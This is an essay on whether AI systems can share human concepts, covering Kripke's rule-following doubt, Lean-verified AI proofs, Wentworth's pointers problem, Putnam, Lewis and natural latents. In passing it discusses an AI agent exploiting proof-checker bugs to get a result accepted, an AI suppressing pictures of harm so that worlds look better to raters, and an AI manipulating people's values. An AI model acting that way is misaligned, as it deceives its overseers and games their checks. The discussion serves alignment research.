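$$x \oplus y = \begin{cases} x + y & \text{if } x, y < 57 \\ 5 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

When somebody asks you for 68 plus 57, you answer 125. Kripke's sceptic says the answer should be 5, because by "plus" you have always meant quus, a function that matches addition on every sum you have ever done but gives 5 here. Having learned to add by counting two heaps together doesn't settle what you meant, because you have counted only finitely many heaps, and the sceptic can reinterpret "count" in the same way. Your dispositions don't settle it either, because people are disposed to make mistakes,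 and nobody is disposed to give any answer for numbers too long to read.

The sceptic's original example fails for a system that derives theorems. Peano arithmetic defines addition by the rules $x + 0 = x$ and $x + S(y) = S(x + y)$, where $S(y)$ is the number after $y$. A system that derived 5 for 68 + 57 would have broken one of these rules. The sceptic can then ask whether "for every $x$" really meant every $x$, and adding more rules won't settle the question. The doubt is harder to answer when it concerns which statements are true, rather than which can be proved. We can detect someone who uses quus by asking for a large enough sum, but no calculation distinguishes standard from non-standard numbers.

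Logical induction does not rule out quus either. Suppose a reasoner has a symbol $f$ and knows only its values for numbers below 57. Both $f(68, 57) = 125$ and $f(68, 57) = 5$ are undecidable, so both keep a probability above zero, and the criterion doesn't require the reasoner to prefer 125. Similarly, if an AI learns "plus" from examples alone, its answer depends on which patterns its training favours.

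Kripke's doubt applies to any finite being, so in principle it is no worse for an AI than for a person. In practice, we have better grounds for expecting another person to continue a rule as we do, since people have similar brains and have corrected one another's sums for centuries. An AI has a different architecture and may have learned a rule that agrees with ours only on cases like those in its training. But we can test an AI on millions of sums and look inside it. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues looked inside a small network trained to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113, so that 68 and 57 give 12. The network represents numbers as rotations around a circle and combines the rotations, which explains why it also gives correct answers for pairs it never saw in training. Kripke would object that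 machines can break, and that whether an output counts as a malfunction depends on what somebody meant the machine to compute. Even so, the finding gives an engineer considerable help in predicting what the network will do.

### What AI systems had proved by the end of 2026

In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts of mathematical results from an internal model, which it had given about 4,000 problems, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that OpenAI revised fourteen more and that about 42% of the main results had formal proofs.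 Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that he expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He was worried mainly about the proofs that nobody had verified in Lean, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

A result from November has had far more independent checking. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with the company's AI model, Claude, to prove the Riemann Hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean code. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after dozens of people had compiled the code and several independently written checkers had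 accepted the proof. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) found that the main theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms.

This is very strong evidence that an AI system can help derive theorems at or beyond the limit of human ability. It is also evidence that the Riemann Hypothesis is true, because the hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that no whole number violates a certain inequality. If a number did violate it, a finite calculation would show this, and Lean could reproduce the calculation. A Lean proof of a false Riemann Hypothesis would therefore make Lean's logic inconsistent. But the proof isn't evidence that Claude can track truth beyond proof, because it has no bearing on statements that Lean's axioms leave open.

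Published proofs are even weaker evidence of a model's degrees of belief. To test those, researchers would have to ask the model how likely each conjecture is to be true before it attempts a proof, and later compare its answers with the outcomes. Solved problems alone would give a biased sample. Infobae reports that Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve, which would make the sample more complete.

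We can now also ask whether humans grasp an AI's mathematical concepts. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the mathematician James Maynard noted that no human yet fully understands the proof. Alpöge admits that he isn't an expert in the parts Claude worked out, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. Anyone can trace a definition in the proof's code back to familiar ones, but they may still not know why it is useful. Yudkowsky hoped to find the concept of diamond in a model written in a readable language, but the Riemann proof shows that people can have every line of such a text without understanding it.

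### From words to formal statements

A checker can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement is what people meant. People had already settled that question for the Riemann Hypothesis. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) gave a formal statement of the hypothesis more than a year before the proof. Experts had vetted the version in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly.

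OpenAI's October manuscripts had no such preparation. Kevin Buzzard, a formalisation expert at Imperial College London, warns in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that AI-written Lean code needs several tests before anyone relies on it, and that nobody had yet run them systematically on the manuscripts. theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes a passage from his post reporting that, of 290 theorems that came with Lean code, around 38 (13%) had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary from the paper.

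That 13% doesn't measure how often the AI misunderstood, because OpenAI never claimed that the code stated the main theorems, and Buzzard's impression is that OpenAI published some formalisations before they were complete. The other 252 could also state something subtly different from what their papers claim. An attempt by Meta in May to formalise 26 textbooks had many errors, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, though experts accepted Anthropic's formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem in September. Papers written by people contain mistakes too. While formalising the classification of finite simple groups, the startup Axiom Math reported 96 minor, correctable errors in 47 published papers.

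The formal and informal versions can also differ in their arguments. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave ChatGPT a false proof that $x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$ is never negative when $x \ge -1$. The proof factorised the expression as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$, which equals −1 at $x = 0$, where the true value is 1. When they asked for a Lean version of this argument, ChatGPT returned a valid proof that used the correct factorisation, $(x-1)^2(x+1)$, so Lean accepted it even though the original argument was wrong.

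Bastounis and colleagues found a similar mismatch in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. To bound the first $m$ derivatives of one function, the paper uses $m + 4$ derivatives of another, while the Lean code uses $m + 5$. They do not claim the paper is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

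Bastounis and colleagues also argue that resolving the ambiguities of mathematical prose is, in general, even harder than the halting problem (deciding whether an arbitrary program stops), which no computer can solve. Their claim concerns methods that would work for every text, so people can still spend years checking one important sentence, as they did with the Riemann Hypothesis. They could check a goal for an AI just as carefully, provided somebody can write it formally.

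### Goals stated in pure logic

Suppose the hospital gives a program the goal "return a sorted list". A list $y_1, \ldots, y_m$ is sorted if $y_i \le y_{i+1}$ for every $i$ from 1 to $m - 1$. The empty list satisfies this condition because it has no neighbours to compare, so a program that always returns the empty list achieves the goal. The goal must also require the output to contain each number exactly as often as the input does. For a list of numbers, only one output meets both conditions.

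The last step of the five-step argument, that the match must hold under strong optimisation, seems to succeed here, because no amount of searching will turn up an unexpected list that meets both conditions. But the specification covers only the output, so a program could meet it and still take a century to run, or send the patients' records to a stranger. And if the hospital wants patients sorted by how much pain they are in, logic determines the order of the scores but not whether the scores measure pain.

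Goals in logic also involve physical concepts when a real machine has to judge success. "Find a proof of this theorem" is a goal in pure logic, whereas "make the proof checker accept" refers to a program that may have faults. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes how AI models helped people find a burst of bugs in Lean's kernel and other checkers during 2026. Some feared that an AI agent would exploit a bug instead of finding a proof, although Breitner had not seen one try this without being asked. He responded by building a checker with its own formal proof of correctness. The Lean community also checked the Riemann proof using an inert export, so malicious code in the original files could have no effect. These precautions make it less likely that a checker will accept something that isn't a proof, just as better sensors make it less likely that a monitor will show normal readings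 while a patient is in discomfort.

### A goal defined as the output of a computation

Perhaps we could define human values as a computation and leave the AI to work out the result. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the general approach indirect normativity. EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* describes it as specifying an AI's values by reference to something like what a rational agent would value under idealised conditions. Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tried to make this precise. In outline, he uses data about a real person's brain to define a mathematical model of that person, then places the model in a simulated setting with enormous computing power and time to think. The AI's goal is whatever this process eventually produces.

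This approach is attractive because nobody has to define pain, fairness or a good life. The definition is long but mathematical, and if the process stops, it has a single output that is the same even in non-standard models. The AI couldn't run the process, so it would need sensible degrees of belief about the output, the kind of uncertainty that logical induction describes. If nobody can guarantee that the process stops, the goal also depends on whether it does, and the true answer may be unprovable.

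Christiano claimed only that, as far as he knew, the proposal was the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions. He did not consider it an adequate solution to AI control.

This definition depends on the physical world in two places. First, it must pick out a person from recorded data. If it chooses the simplest program that reproduces the recording, that program may not contain the person, just as AIXI's best predictor of its webcam feed might contain a distant civilisation instead of a room. Second, even an accurate model of the person's brain would leave open whether their judgement would survive a very long stay in a simulation.

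The output also has to guide action. A fixed computation has the same output whatever the AI does, so the goal "make this number large" gives the AI no reason to prefer one plan to another. The process must either produce a rule for scoring events in our world or contain a model of our world in which the AI's choices affect what happens. If the simulated person decides that patients should be free of pain, something still has to connect "patient" and "pain" to the model the AI uses to plan. The simulated person would have to solve ontology identification for us, though with far more time and computing power than we have.

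## What human concepts refer to

So far this report has discussed the difficulty of finding human concepts inside a machine's model. Those concepts come from people's own models of the world, which may be wrong about what the world contains. Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, asks what an AI should do when people value things that may not exist outside their models.

### The pointers problem

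Wentworth treats a person as an ideal reasoner. The person's model $M$ has variables $X$ linked by cause and effect, and the person chooses the action $a$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_M[\,u(X) \mid do(a)\,],$$

where $u$ is the utility function and $do(a)$ means that the person brings $a$ about rather than merely seeing it happen. A few of the variables are observations, such as the light reaching the eye. Most are latent, including trees, cars and other people's moods, and utility depends mainly on these. The pointers problem is to find which functions of which variables, in the environment or in another model, correspond to the person's latent variables, if any do, and to say what "correspond" means.

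You can only estimate $u$. If you paid somebody to engrave your name on a spacecraft leaving the solar system, you would care whether they did it even if you could never find out. A helpful AI should therefore optimize for the true value of $u$, not your estimate of it. But the inputs to $u$ come from your model of the world and may not exist outside it.

Suppose an AI learns what a person wants by showing them pictures of possible worlds and asking them to rank the worlds. Some of the worlds contain a genocide in a remote country. The person marks down worlds whose pictures include mass graves, probably in news reports, and doesn't notice the genocide in the rest. The AI learns that people prefer an unreported genocide to a reported one. For example, suppose a genocide lowers utility by 100, and the person believes that one in a hundred worlds without such pictures conceals one. They will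 mark down every world without such pictures by 1, even a world where the AI has suppressed the pictures and the true loss is 100. Their estimate is reasonable only if nothing is choosing worlds for how they look.

The AI could instead describe its possible actions and ask the person to rank them. The person would then have to predict the consequences, which requires an accurate model of the world that includes those actions. A premodern thinker's model, for example, did not include genetic engineering.

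The AI also cannot simply work out people's values from their behaviour. Suppose a person's utility is a sum, $\sum_i f_i(X_i)$, and a decision affects only $X_3$. The person needs to compare only values of $f_3(X_3)$, so the AI learns nothing about the other terms from the decision. If one of those terms is the happiness of people they will never meet or influence, the AI cannot learn from any of their choices how much they care about it.

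In Wentworth's hardest case, someone values the happiness of ghosts, which don't exist. The person wants the ghosts to be happy, not just to believe that they are. One reply is that no ghost is then unhappy, and the person's other values stay the same. Abram Demski makes the case harder with an imagined community that justifies honesty, hard work and not killing relatives by the need to please its ancestors' ghosts. Members who learned that the ghosts don't exist would not trust their first reaction as a guide to what they really valued. An AI could predict that reaction perfectly without being able to determine whether it should act on it.

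In these cases, an AI that plans with the person's model will predict badly, but a better model may not contain the things the person values. A review in the comments under *The Pointers Problem* compares this to the trouble De Blanc's agent had when it replaced its own model. The reviewer argues that because people learn, their values must already apply to many possible theories. The reviewer proposes a loose base model with a reward $r$ on its states. Each detailed theory comes with a map $\iota$ from its own states to those of the base model, and a detailed state $s$ has the reward $r(\iota(s))$. This works as long as the base model is vague enough to fit the real world, because the agent can never revise it. For example, if the base model contained ghosts, the agent would have to count something as a ghost in every theory.

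### Variations and an objection

Demski thinks talk of pointers covers several problems. People can't assess a whole world, so somebody has to define what a more accurate assessment would be. An AI may need the goal of helping people before it has a full description of what they want. A person's behaviour fits many combinations of values and mistakes, and Armstrong has shown that a preference for simple explanations does not rule out the wrong ones. An AI might also manipulate people into having values that are easier to satisfy.

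Demski regards a mismatch of ontologies as Wentworth's main subject and uses depression as an example. People speak of depression as a single hidden condition, but many psychologists think it is a set of symptoms that reinforce one another. An AI might model all the links between the symptoms and have no variable for depression. It shouldn't aim to convince people that depression has gone, and it would be less effective if it went back to their cruder model. Demski suggests that it should use models that people themselves would judge to track what they care about. Most of us would trust an outstanding psychiatrist's judgement of who is depressed over our own, even if the psychiatrist's theory didn't include depression as we imagine it. The suggestion allows the AI to use a better understanding than ours, but it relies on our being good judges of whom to trust.

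One commenter objected that Wentworth had combined two different problems. In the commenter's example, a human and an alien talk until both understand exactly what humans mean by happiness, but the alien still doesn't care about it. The word "happiness" already refers to the right thing, and the remaining problem is to build a training signal for a concept the alien already has. The right signal depends on the alien, since one might obey a clear sentence while another might need rewards or brain surgery. Wentworth replied that whether a concept has a counterpart is only part of the pointers problem, and that the sentence, the rewards or the target of the surgery must still pick out the intended thing and nothing else. That is true, but the commenter's distinction is still useful. In the five-step argument, whether a counterpart exists belongs to the second step, picking it out belongs to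 the third, and making the alien care belongs to the fourth.

### Rabbits and rabbit parts

Wentworth assumes that a concept such as "tree" refers to something in the world. Several philosophers have doubted that anything determines what such a concept refers to.

W. V. Quine, in *Word and Object* (1960), imagines a linguist studying an unknown language. A rabbit runs past and a speaker says "gavagai". The linguist writes down "rabbit", but the word might mean "undetached rabbit part" or "brief stage in the life of a rabbit". Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at its parts and at a stage of its life. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is *the same* as that one, but must first translate "the same", and can translate it to suit any of these readings. Quine concludes that translation manuals could conflict with each other and still all fit everything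 speakers are disposed to say. He calls this the indeterminacy of translation, and he denies that any further fact makes one manual right.

An engineer who labels an AI's internal variables faces the same problem as Quine's linguist, who must work out what a foreign word refers to, but the engineer can also inspect the system's internals. Quine's alternative readings, such as "rabbit" and "undetached rabbit parts", are mostly harmless to the engineer. If two readings of a variable fit everything the system would ever say or do, the system will fetch the same rabbit under both. The greater risk comes from readings that agree on every case so far but differ later, such as "in pain" and "makes the nurse think of pain".

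### Putnam's model-theoretic argument

Putnam (1980), in *Models and Reality*, uses mathematical logic to argue for a more general doubt about whether our use of words determines what they refer to. Suppose scientists arrive at an ideal theory that is consistent and right about everything anyone could observe. Because the theory is consistent, it has a model, by the same theorem that produces non-standard numbers. Putnam takes such a model and replaces its stand-ins for observable things with the things themselves. The result is an interpretation of our language that fits every observation and makes the whole theory true. It may assign something bizarre to "electron", but nothing in our use of the word rules that out. So if use alone determines meaning, the ideal theory is true whatever the unobservable part of the world is like.

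The same thing can happen to ordinary words if the only fixed points are people's sensations. An interpretation $I$ gives each name an object and each general term a set of objects. Let $\pi$ be any reshuffling of all the objects in the world, and define a new interpretation by

$$I'(\text{name}) = \pi(I(\text{name})), \qquad I'(\text{term}) = \{\pi(x) : x \in I(\text{term})\}.$$

If $\pi$ swaps cats with dogs, "Tibbles" names a dog and "cat" applies to dogs, so "Tibbles is a cat" is still true. If we reinterpret "purrs", "chases" and every other term in the same way, no sentence changes its truth value.

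Putnam rejects the natural reply that "cat" refers to cats because cats cause us to use the word. He calls this "just adding more theory", because the sentence "cats cause our use of 'cat'" also needs interpreting, and it stays true under the reshuffled interpretation if "cause" is reinterpreted too. He raises the same difficulty for computers. Psychologists who compare the brain to a computer suppose that the brain calculates in an internal language, but Putnam argues that a program for using that language refers only to what is inside the machine.

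Putnam still holds that "cat" refers to cats, not dogs. He blames the apparent doubt about this on the idea that we could know everything about how to use a language and still have to choose an interpretation for it. He thinks that understanding a sentence is knowing how to verify it, which makes it trivial that "cat" refers to cats. He is arguing against realists who think that even an ideal theory could be false.

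Putnam's argument matters for Wentworth's distinction between true and estimated values, though less than it might seem. A concealed mass grave is observable even if nobody looks at it, so an ideal theory in Putnam's sense would have to include it. His argument threatens only the idea that we could be wrong about something no observation could reveal. A complete reshuffle of what words refer to also leaves an AI's behaviour unchanged. For alignment, the lesson is that more text, even text about how words connect to the world, cannot by itself make that connection.

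### What the world contributes

Putnam and Kripke argued that the world helps to fix what words refer to, a view known as externalism. In *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975), Putnam imagines a distant planet where the liquid in the lakes looks and tastes like water but is a different chemical, which he calls XYZ. In 1750 nobody on either planet could have told the two liquids apart, yet "water" already referred to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on the other planet. Kripke's *Naming and Necessity*, based on lectures from 1970, gives a related account of names and natural kinds, in which a community attaches a word to a sample and later speakers intend to use it for the same thing as the people they learned it from.

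For some concepts, this offers a way out of Wentworth's dilemma. Somebody in 1750 who wanted clean water for their village already wanted H₂O, so an AI could discard their chemistry and still give them what they valued. The same idea suggests that AIXI-atomic might have been able to rebind its goal by taking "carbon" to mean whatever the known samples of carbon have in common. But samples share many properties, and they may also be less alike than people think. Jade, for example, turned out to be two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, and people went on using the word for both.

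The account also suggests that a language model's word "water" could refer to water, since the model learned the word from people who used it that way. But someone can refer to a thing without being able to recognize it. Putnam said he could not tell a beech from an elm, though he could refer to either by relying on experts. To cut down the diseased elms, he would also need to be able to identify them.

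Externalism doesn't explain how the first users of a word singled out the right feature of the sample. Putnam says that his and Kripke's theories assume this ability.

### Eligible properties

Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, accepts part of the argument. A detective can introduce the name "Jack the Ripper" for whoever committed certain murders, because the words in that description already refer to things. But we can't introduce our entire vocabulary at once by saying that our words refer to whatever makes our total theory true, because almost any world would supply some interpretation that makes it true. Lewis infers that something besides our theory must constrain reference.

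He thinks the "more theory" reply confuses meeting a constraint with making the sentence that states it true. If causation constrains reference, a correct interpretation has to respect the actual causal links, however it interprets the sentence "causation constrains reference".

Lewis favours a constraint based on the things we refer to. A class is more eligible to be meant if its boundaries follow real similarities in nature. The class of silver things is more eligible than the class of metal things, which is more eligible than the class of green things. "Grue" things rank lower still. In one common version, a thing is grue if it is green and somebody examines it before a certain date, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Countless classes whose members have nothing in common rank far below all of these. For Lewis, the right interpretation best balances making our theory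 true with choosing eligible referents, so "cat" refers to cats even if some jumble of objects would fit our sentences equally well.

Without some ranking of this kind, similarity means very little, because any two things share countless properties. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to David Lewis's Metaphysics*, Lewis complains that properties in general "carve reality at the joints—and everywhere else as well". He argues in *New Work* (1983) that physics discovers which properties are the natural ones. On this view, when physicists found that neutrinos are not all alike, they discovered a difference in natural properties, since it is trivially true that different neutrinos belong to different classes.

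Lewis's position requires a substantial claim about the world. Van Fraassen (1997), in *Putnam's Paradox*, calls it "anti-nominalism" because it holds that classes are real and that some are natural and others arbitrary. Even if Lewis is right about what "silver" means, a system may have learned to detect something else, such as a shiny surface. Work on natural latents addresses the separate question of whether different learners would settle on the same variables.

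### Six concepts, from temperature to fairness

Philosophers' examples tend to be easy. *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026) similarly criticizes research on abstraction for relying on gases, trees and dogs when its readers often care about concepts such as loyalty and goodness. It proposes a graded list of test cases that ends with monogamy and consciousness. Much depends on how far down such a list the idea of "the same concept" still makes sense.

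**Temperature.** Physicists define temperature by $1/T = \partial S/\partial E$, where $\partial S/\partial E$ is the rate at which a system's entropy grows as it gains energy. In a simple gas, this makes temperature proportional to the average energy of the molecules' motion. Lewis describes heat as whatever plays a certain familiar role, which in our world is played by molecular motion. An AI has our concept of temperature if some quantity in its model rises and falls with $T$ and predicts which way heat will flow. We can check this with a thermometer, whatever the AI calls the quantity. In extreme cases, "temperature" could still refer to either the physicists' quantity or the average energy of motion. The spins of atomic nuclei in a crystal can have a negative temperature by the physicists' definition, but an average energy of motion can't be negative.

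**Dog.** Dogs have common ancestors and very similar genes, so externalism works for "dog" much as it does for "water". Dogs are a less eligible kind than silver, and the kind has a vague boundary, as wolf-dog hybrids show. An AI has our concept of a dog if it sorts animals as we do, except in cases where we hesitate too. It should also classify by kind rather than appearance, and so exclude a robot that looks exactly like a spaniel.

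**Chair.** A commenter on *A Test Suite for Concepts* doubts that "chair" is a natural category, since office chairs, rocking chairs and aeroplane seats have in common only that they suit one sitting person. This depends on human bodies and habits rather than on what chairs are made of, so an AI that modelled only the furniture would miss it. People also disagree about borderline cases. The linguist William Labov found in 1973 that they draw the line between cups and bowls in different places, and disagree most about unusual vessels. It is therefore sensible to use a statistical standard for chairs, by which an AI has our concept if it agrees with people about as often as they agree with one another.

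**Money.** A perfect forgery may match a real banknote atom for atom, so examining the note alone cannot show whether it is money. That depends on where the note came from and what a community accepts. Prisoners of war have used cigarettes as money, and those cigarettes stopped being money when the camps closed. Externalism applies to money only if the "sample" is a whole social practice. "The same concept" has a clear meaning once somebody specifies the community, the date and the measure (central banks publish several measures of the money supply). The meaning becomes less clear if the AI is powerful enough to change what people accept. An AI told to make a charity rich could succeed by earning money, or by persuading everyone to treat the charity's raffle tickets as money.

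Kripke pointed out that pain differs from heat. Something can feel hot without being hot, so scientists could discover what heat is behind the feeling, but anything that feels like pain is pain. Lewis's *Mad Pain and Martian Pain* (1980) describes two cases that separate the usual human brain state from the role pain usually plays. His madman is in pain, but exercise on an empty stomach causes it, and it makes him think about mathematics. His Martian has pain with all the usual causes and effects, but it consists of cavities inflating in his feet. If "pain" means the usual human brain state, the Martian has none, and if it means whatever plays the usual role, the madman has none. In an adult patient with a broken leg, the feeling, the brain state and the role all occur together, so we can test the claim that an AI has our concept of pain against what patients tell us. For a fish, an unresponsive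 patient or another machine, the claim has no clear meaning until we say which of the three we meant, and most of us have never decided.

**Fairness.** Suppose the hospital has one dose of a painkiller left. It could go to the patient in the most pain, to the one who has waited longest, or to the winner of a lottery. People who disagree about this all understand the word "fair". A commenter on *A Test Suite for Concepts* observes that words like "honesty" include a judgement that the behaviour is good, and the same holds for fairness. In the early 1990s, the philosophers Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons adapted Putnam's thought experiment to show why externalism fails for moral words. They imagined a planet whose people use moral words to guide their lives as we do, but apply them to different actions. When these people call XYZ "water", they are talking about another liquid, but when they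 call an act right that we call wrong, they seem to be disagreeing with us. So the samples a community labels "fair" do not settle what fairness is. Lewis's eligible properties don't help much either, since need, waiting time and equal chances all look about equally natural. Because people don't share a single concept of fairness, an AI might predict every person's verdict on the last dose and still have no single concept to share with them.

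## When two minds are bound to share a concept

Lewis argued that some classes are more natural than others, but a learner might predict the world well without using the natural ones. According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, this rarely happens, and many kinds of mind in the same environment will arrive at roughly the same concepts.

Wentworth's statement of the hypothesis, quoted in LessWrong's *Natural Abstraction*, makes one claim about the world and one about minds. The first is that for most systems, the information that matters far away is much simpler than the system itself, and that these simple summaries are the concepts people typically use. A litre of air contains more than $10^{22}$ molecules, but its temperature and pressure summarize nearly everything about it that could affect someone across the room. The second is that a wide variety of minds will learn approximately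 the same summaries.

If this is true of pain as well as air, the second step of the five-step argument follows. The care system's model would contain a concept of pain that matches ours even if nobody had tried to put it there.

### Why minds might converge

Almost anyone shown a mixed bunch of tulips and sunflowers will see two kinds of flower, even if they know little botany. *A visual guide to natural latents* starts from this intuition. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, offer a stronger argument from the way babies learn words. Suppose a child knows 1,000 objects. There are $2^{1000}$ ways to choose which of them a word applies to, and each answer to "is this one a dog?" gives at most one bit of information. A child with no prior idea of which groupings were likely would need about 1,000 answers. Real children need only a handful of examples, so they must have narrowed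 the possible meanings to a small number before they hear the word.

This shows that people group things alike, but that could be because they have similar brains. The hypothesis requires the groupings to come from the world, so evidence from other kinds of learner matters more. Wentworth and Lorell point to neural networks, which seem to contain many concepts that people recognise and often develop similar representations when trained separately. They conclude that convergence is largely the default. But they think a guarantee is still missing, meaning a property that Alice could give her own concept to ensure that it translates into any other learner's terms.

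### The theorem

Alice and Bob each have a probabilistic model of the same data, which come in two parts, $X_1$ and $X_2$. They agree exactly on how probable every pair of values is. Each model also has a latent variable, $\Lambda^A$ for Alice and $\Lambda^B$ for Bob, and these may be completely different. The only requirement is that each latent explains everything that connects the two parts. Once you know its value $\lambda$, learning $X_1$ tells you nothing more about $X_2$:

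$$P(x_1, x_2 \mid \lambda) = P(x_1 \mid \lambda)\,P(x_2 \mid \lambda).$$

Wentworth and Lorell call this condition "mediation". The bias of a loaded die mediates between its rolls, because somebody who knows the bias learns nothing about the next roll from the last one.

A latent meets a further condition, redundancy, if you can work out its value from $X_1$ alone and also from $X_2$ alone:

$$\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2).$$

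For example, you can tell the colour of a bicycle from any small patch of a photograph of it. A latent that meets both conditions is a natural latent.

According to the theorem, Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of any mediating latent Bob might use if and only if hers is a natural latent. If her latent is a function of his, anyone who knows the value of his could in principle work out the value of hers.

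To see why a natural latent is enough, suppose that Alice's latent is either "hot" or "cold", and that the two are equally likely given some value of Bob's latent. Alice's latent can be determined from $X_1$ alone or from $X_2$ alone. But the two parts are independent given Bob's latent, so a quarter of the time $X_1$ would indicate "hot" while $X_2$ indicated "cold". Alice is certain that the two parts never conflict, and Bob makes the same predictions as she does, so he is certain of it too. Bob's latent must therefore determine Alice's.

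The proof in the other direction relies on Bob being free to use any latent that mediates. $X_1$ itself mediates, because once we know $X_1$, learning it again tells us nothing new about $X_2$. If Alice's latent is a function of whatever Bob chooses, it has to be a function of $X_1$. Bob could equally have chosen $X_2$, so it has to be a function of $X_2$ as well, and this is the redundancy condition. The assumptions allow Bob to use half the data as a concept, as a system on the ward would if it used the monitor's reading where we would use pain.

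If Alice and Bob both have natural latents over the same two parts, each latent is a function of the other, so they carry the same information under different labels. A natural latent is also the smallest mediator, since every other mediator determines it, and the largest redundant variable, since it determines every other one. Wentworth and Lorell therefore expect many systems to use natural latents. A system that has to make its predictions through a channel with limited capacity would keep the smallest mediator, and a system that has to work when some of its inputs fail would rely on variables it can read from any of them. The theorem doesn't prove these arguments for convergence.

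### Two thousand flips of a coin

Real data hardly ever meet the conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell also prove a version that allows for error. They measure uncertainty by entropy, in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit before you flip it, and a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of zero. The redundancy error $\epsilon_{red}$ is the entropy that Alice's latent still has after you see one part of the data. The mediation error $\epsilon_{med}$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the measure de Blanc used, between the true distribution and one in which Bob's latent mediates perfectly. Bob's latent then leaves at most

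$$\epsilon_{med} + 2\,\epsilon_{red}$$

bits of uncertainty about Alice's.

In their worked example, Carol has a coin whose bias is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. She flips it 1,000 times and takes the median, which is the side that came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The bias mediates between the two batches exactly, so $\epsilon_{med} = 0$. The first batch's median is almost redundant, because the first batch determines it and the second batch nearly always has the same median.

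The two medians are likely to differ only if the bias is close to one half. A thousand flips reveal the bias to within about 0.03, so the doubtful region runs from about 0.47 to 0.53, which is 6% of the possible biases. In that region the first median is roughly as uncertain as a fair coin, so its uncertainty averaged over all possible biases should be about 0.06 bits. The exact calculation gives 0.058. By the theorem, the coin's bias determines the median to within $2 \times 0.058$, or about 0.12 bits. Carol can halve this bound by tracking the two redundancy errors separately, because the first batch determines its own median exactly.

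The guarantee holds in only one direction here. Someone who knows the bias can nearly always name the median, but knowing the median isn't enough to work out the bias. The median also doesn't mediate between the batches, because even if you know it, seeing 900 heads in the first batch would lead you to expect about 900 in the second, and not merely a majority.

Temperature in a gas comes much closer to meeting both conditions. In a sealed container of gas at equilibrium, let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be the exact states of the molecules in two separate regions. You can estimate the temperature very precisely from either region alone. Collisions scramble everything else, so once you know the temperature, the state of one region gives almost no information about the other. If an alien physicist predicted both regions as well as we do, and had a variable that explained what the regions have in common,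 the physicist could work out our temperature from that variable.

### When predictions are only close

The guarantee of a shared concept requires Alice and Bob to assign the same probability to every possible observation, and two real learners never will. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2024) had already shown that the guarantee can fail when their predictions are only close.

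In their example, a channel takes in a million random bits, $X_1$, and outputs a million bits, $X_2$, which are a copy of the input if the channel works and random if it is broken. Alice is almost certain that it works, and puts the probability that it is broken at $2^{-50}$, less than one in a thousand trillion. Bob's probabilities are the reverse. For Alice, the million bits of input are very nearly a natural latent, since she can read them off either end. Bob thinks that nothing connects the two ends, so for him the natural latent is empty. Each latent meets the conditions to within about a billionth of a bit, yet one contains a million bits more than the other.

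By the usual measure, however, the two sets of predictions are only about 50 bits apart. The amount of information in a record of 50 coin flips would be enough evidence to turn Alice's view into Bob's.

One commenter doubted that this is a defect, because a little evidence should sometimes change our concepts a great deal. A short paper reporting a decisive experiment could make neuroscientists abandon one theory of the brain for another. Another commenter suggested that a realistic agent would keep a separate latent for each hypothesis instead of looking for a single latent to cover the mixture. Both points seem right, but they don't restore the guarantee, because a nurse and a care system could easily disagree as sharply as Alice and Bob, for instance over whether a new drug relieves pain or only hides it.

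Wentworth and Lorell also looked for latents that would survive such disagreements. One candidate comes from resampling, or drawing a fresh value for each part of the data given the others. In the channel example, the two resampled latents still differ by about a million bits, but the agents agree to within about 100 bits on what any given value of the latent implies about the data. A month later, Wentworth and Lorell proved a general bound of this kind, which they call mediocre because it gets worse as the number of variables grows.

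The 2025 theorem tolerates errors in mediation and redundancy but still assumes that the two minds make identical predictions. In the comments under *Natural Latents*, a co-author acknowledges that their results don't tolerate predictions that agree only approximately, though they have ways to partly work around this.

### Dividing up the data

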